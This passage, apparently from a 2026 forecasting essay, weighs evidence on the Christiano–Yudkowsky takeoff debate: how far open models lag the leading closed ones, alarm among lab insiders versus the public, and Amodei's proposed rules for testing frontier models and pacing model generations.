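| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.5 months |

The lag has moved up and down without a clear trend. In August the AI Futures Project cited a lag of about four months on the same index, but thought the true lag might be larger.

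All this favours Hanson and Christiano, who expected progress to be spread across an industry rather than to come from one small project. But the evidence is only moderate, because public scores leave out the stronger models that labs keep to themselves, and Hong's tests showed that models with equal scores on the index can differ widely at real work. Also, Yudkowsky's prediction mainly concerns what happens after AI can improve itself, when even a lead of a few weeks could matter a great deal.

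### Alarm before takeoff

Christiano thought everyone would probably be freaking out before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that governments had reacted to Covid, but American drug regulators had kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries had stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had most of what they needed. He expected governments to respond to AI in much the same way.

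By late 2026 the people closest to the technology were alarmed. The lab employees' July letter on pacing AI development had about 1,337 signatures by Clark's count, more than in some earlier reports. The signatories included chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some mathematicians were alarmed too. Aaronson mentions the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned OpenAI's October release and pointed out that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Many people online mocked the condemnation, and Aaronson says the group speaks only for its members, but he also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press the labs to pace AI progress.

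There was less sign of alarm among the general public, at least in the survey AI Futures Project had been following. Alarm among insiders is more warning than Yudkowsky thought the world could count on, but it falls well short of everyone freaking out, so it slightly favours Christiano.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the July letter. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

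One of Amodei's proposals would directly affect the speed of takeoff by making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would set a minimum for what Forethought calls generation time, and allow at most four to six such models a year. The minimum would hold only if the rule bound every lab near the frontier. Two labs are tied for the lead and several others are about half a year behind, so if the rule bound only the leader, another lab would soon overtake it.
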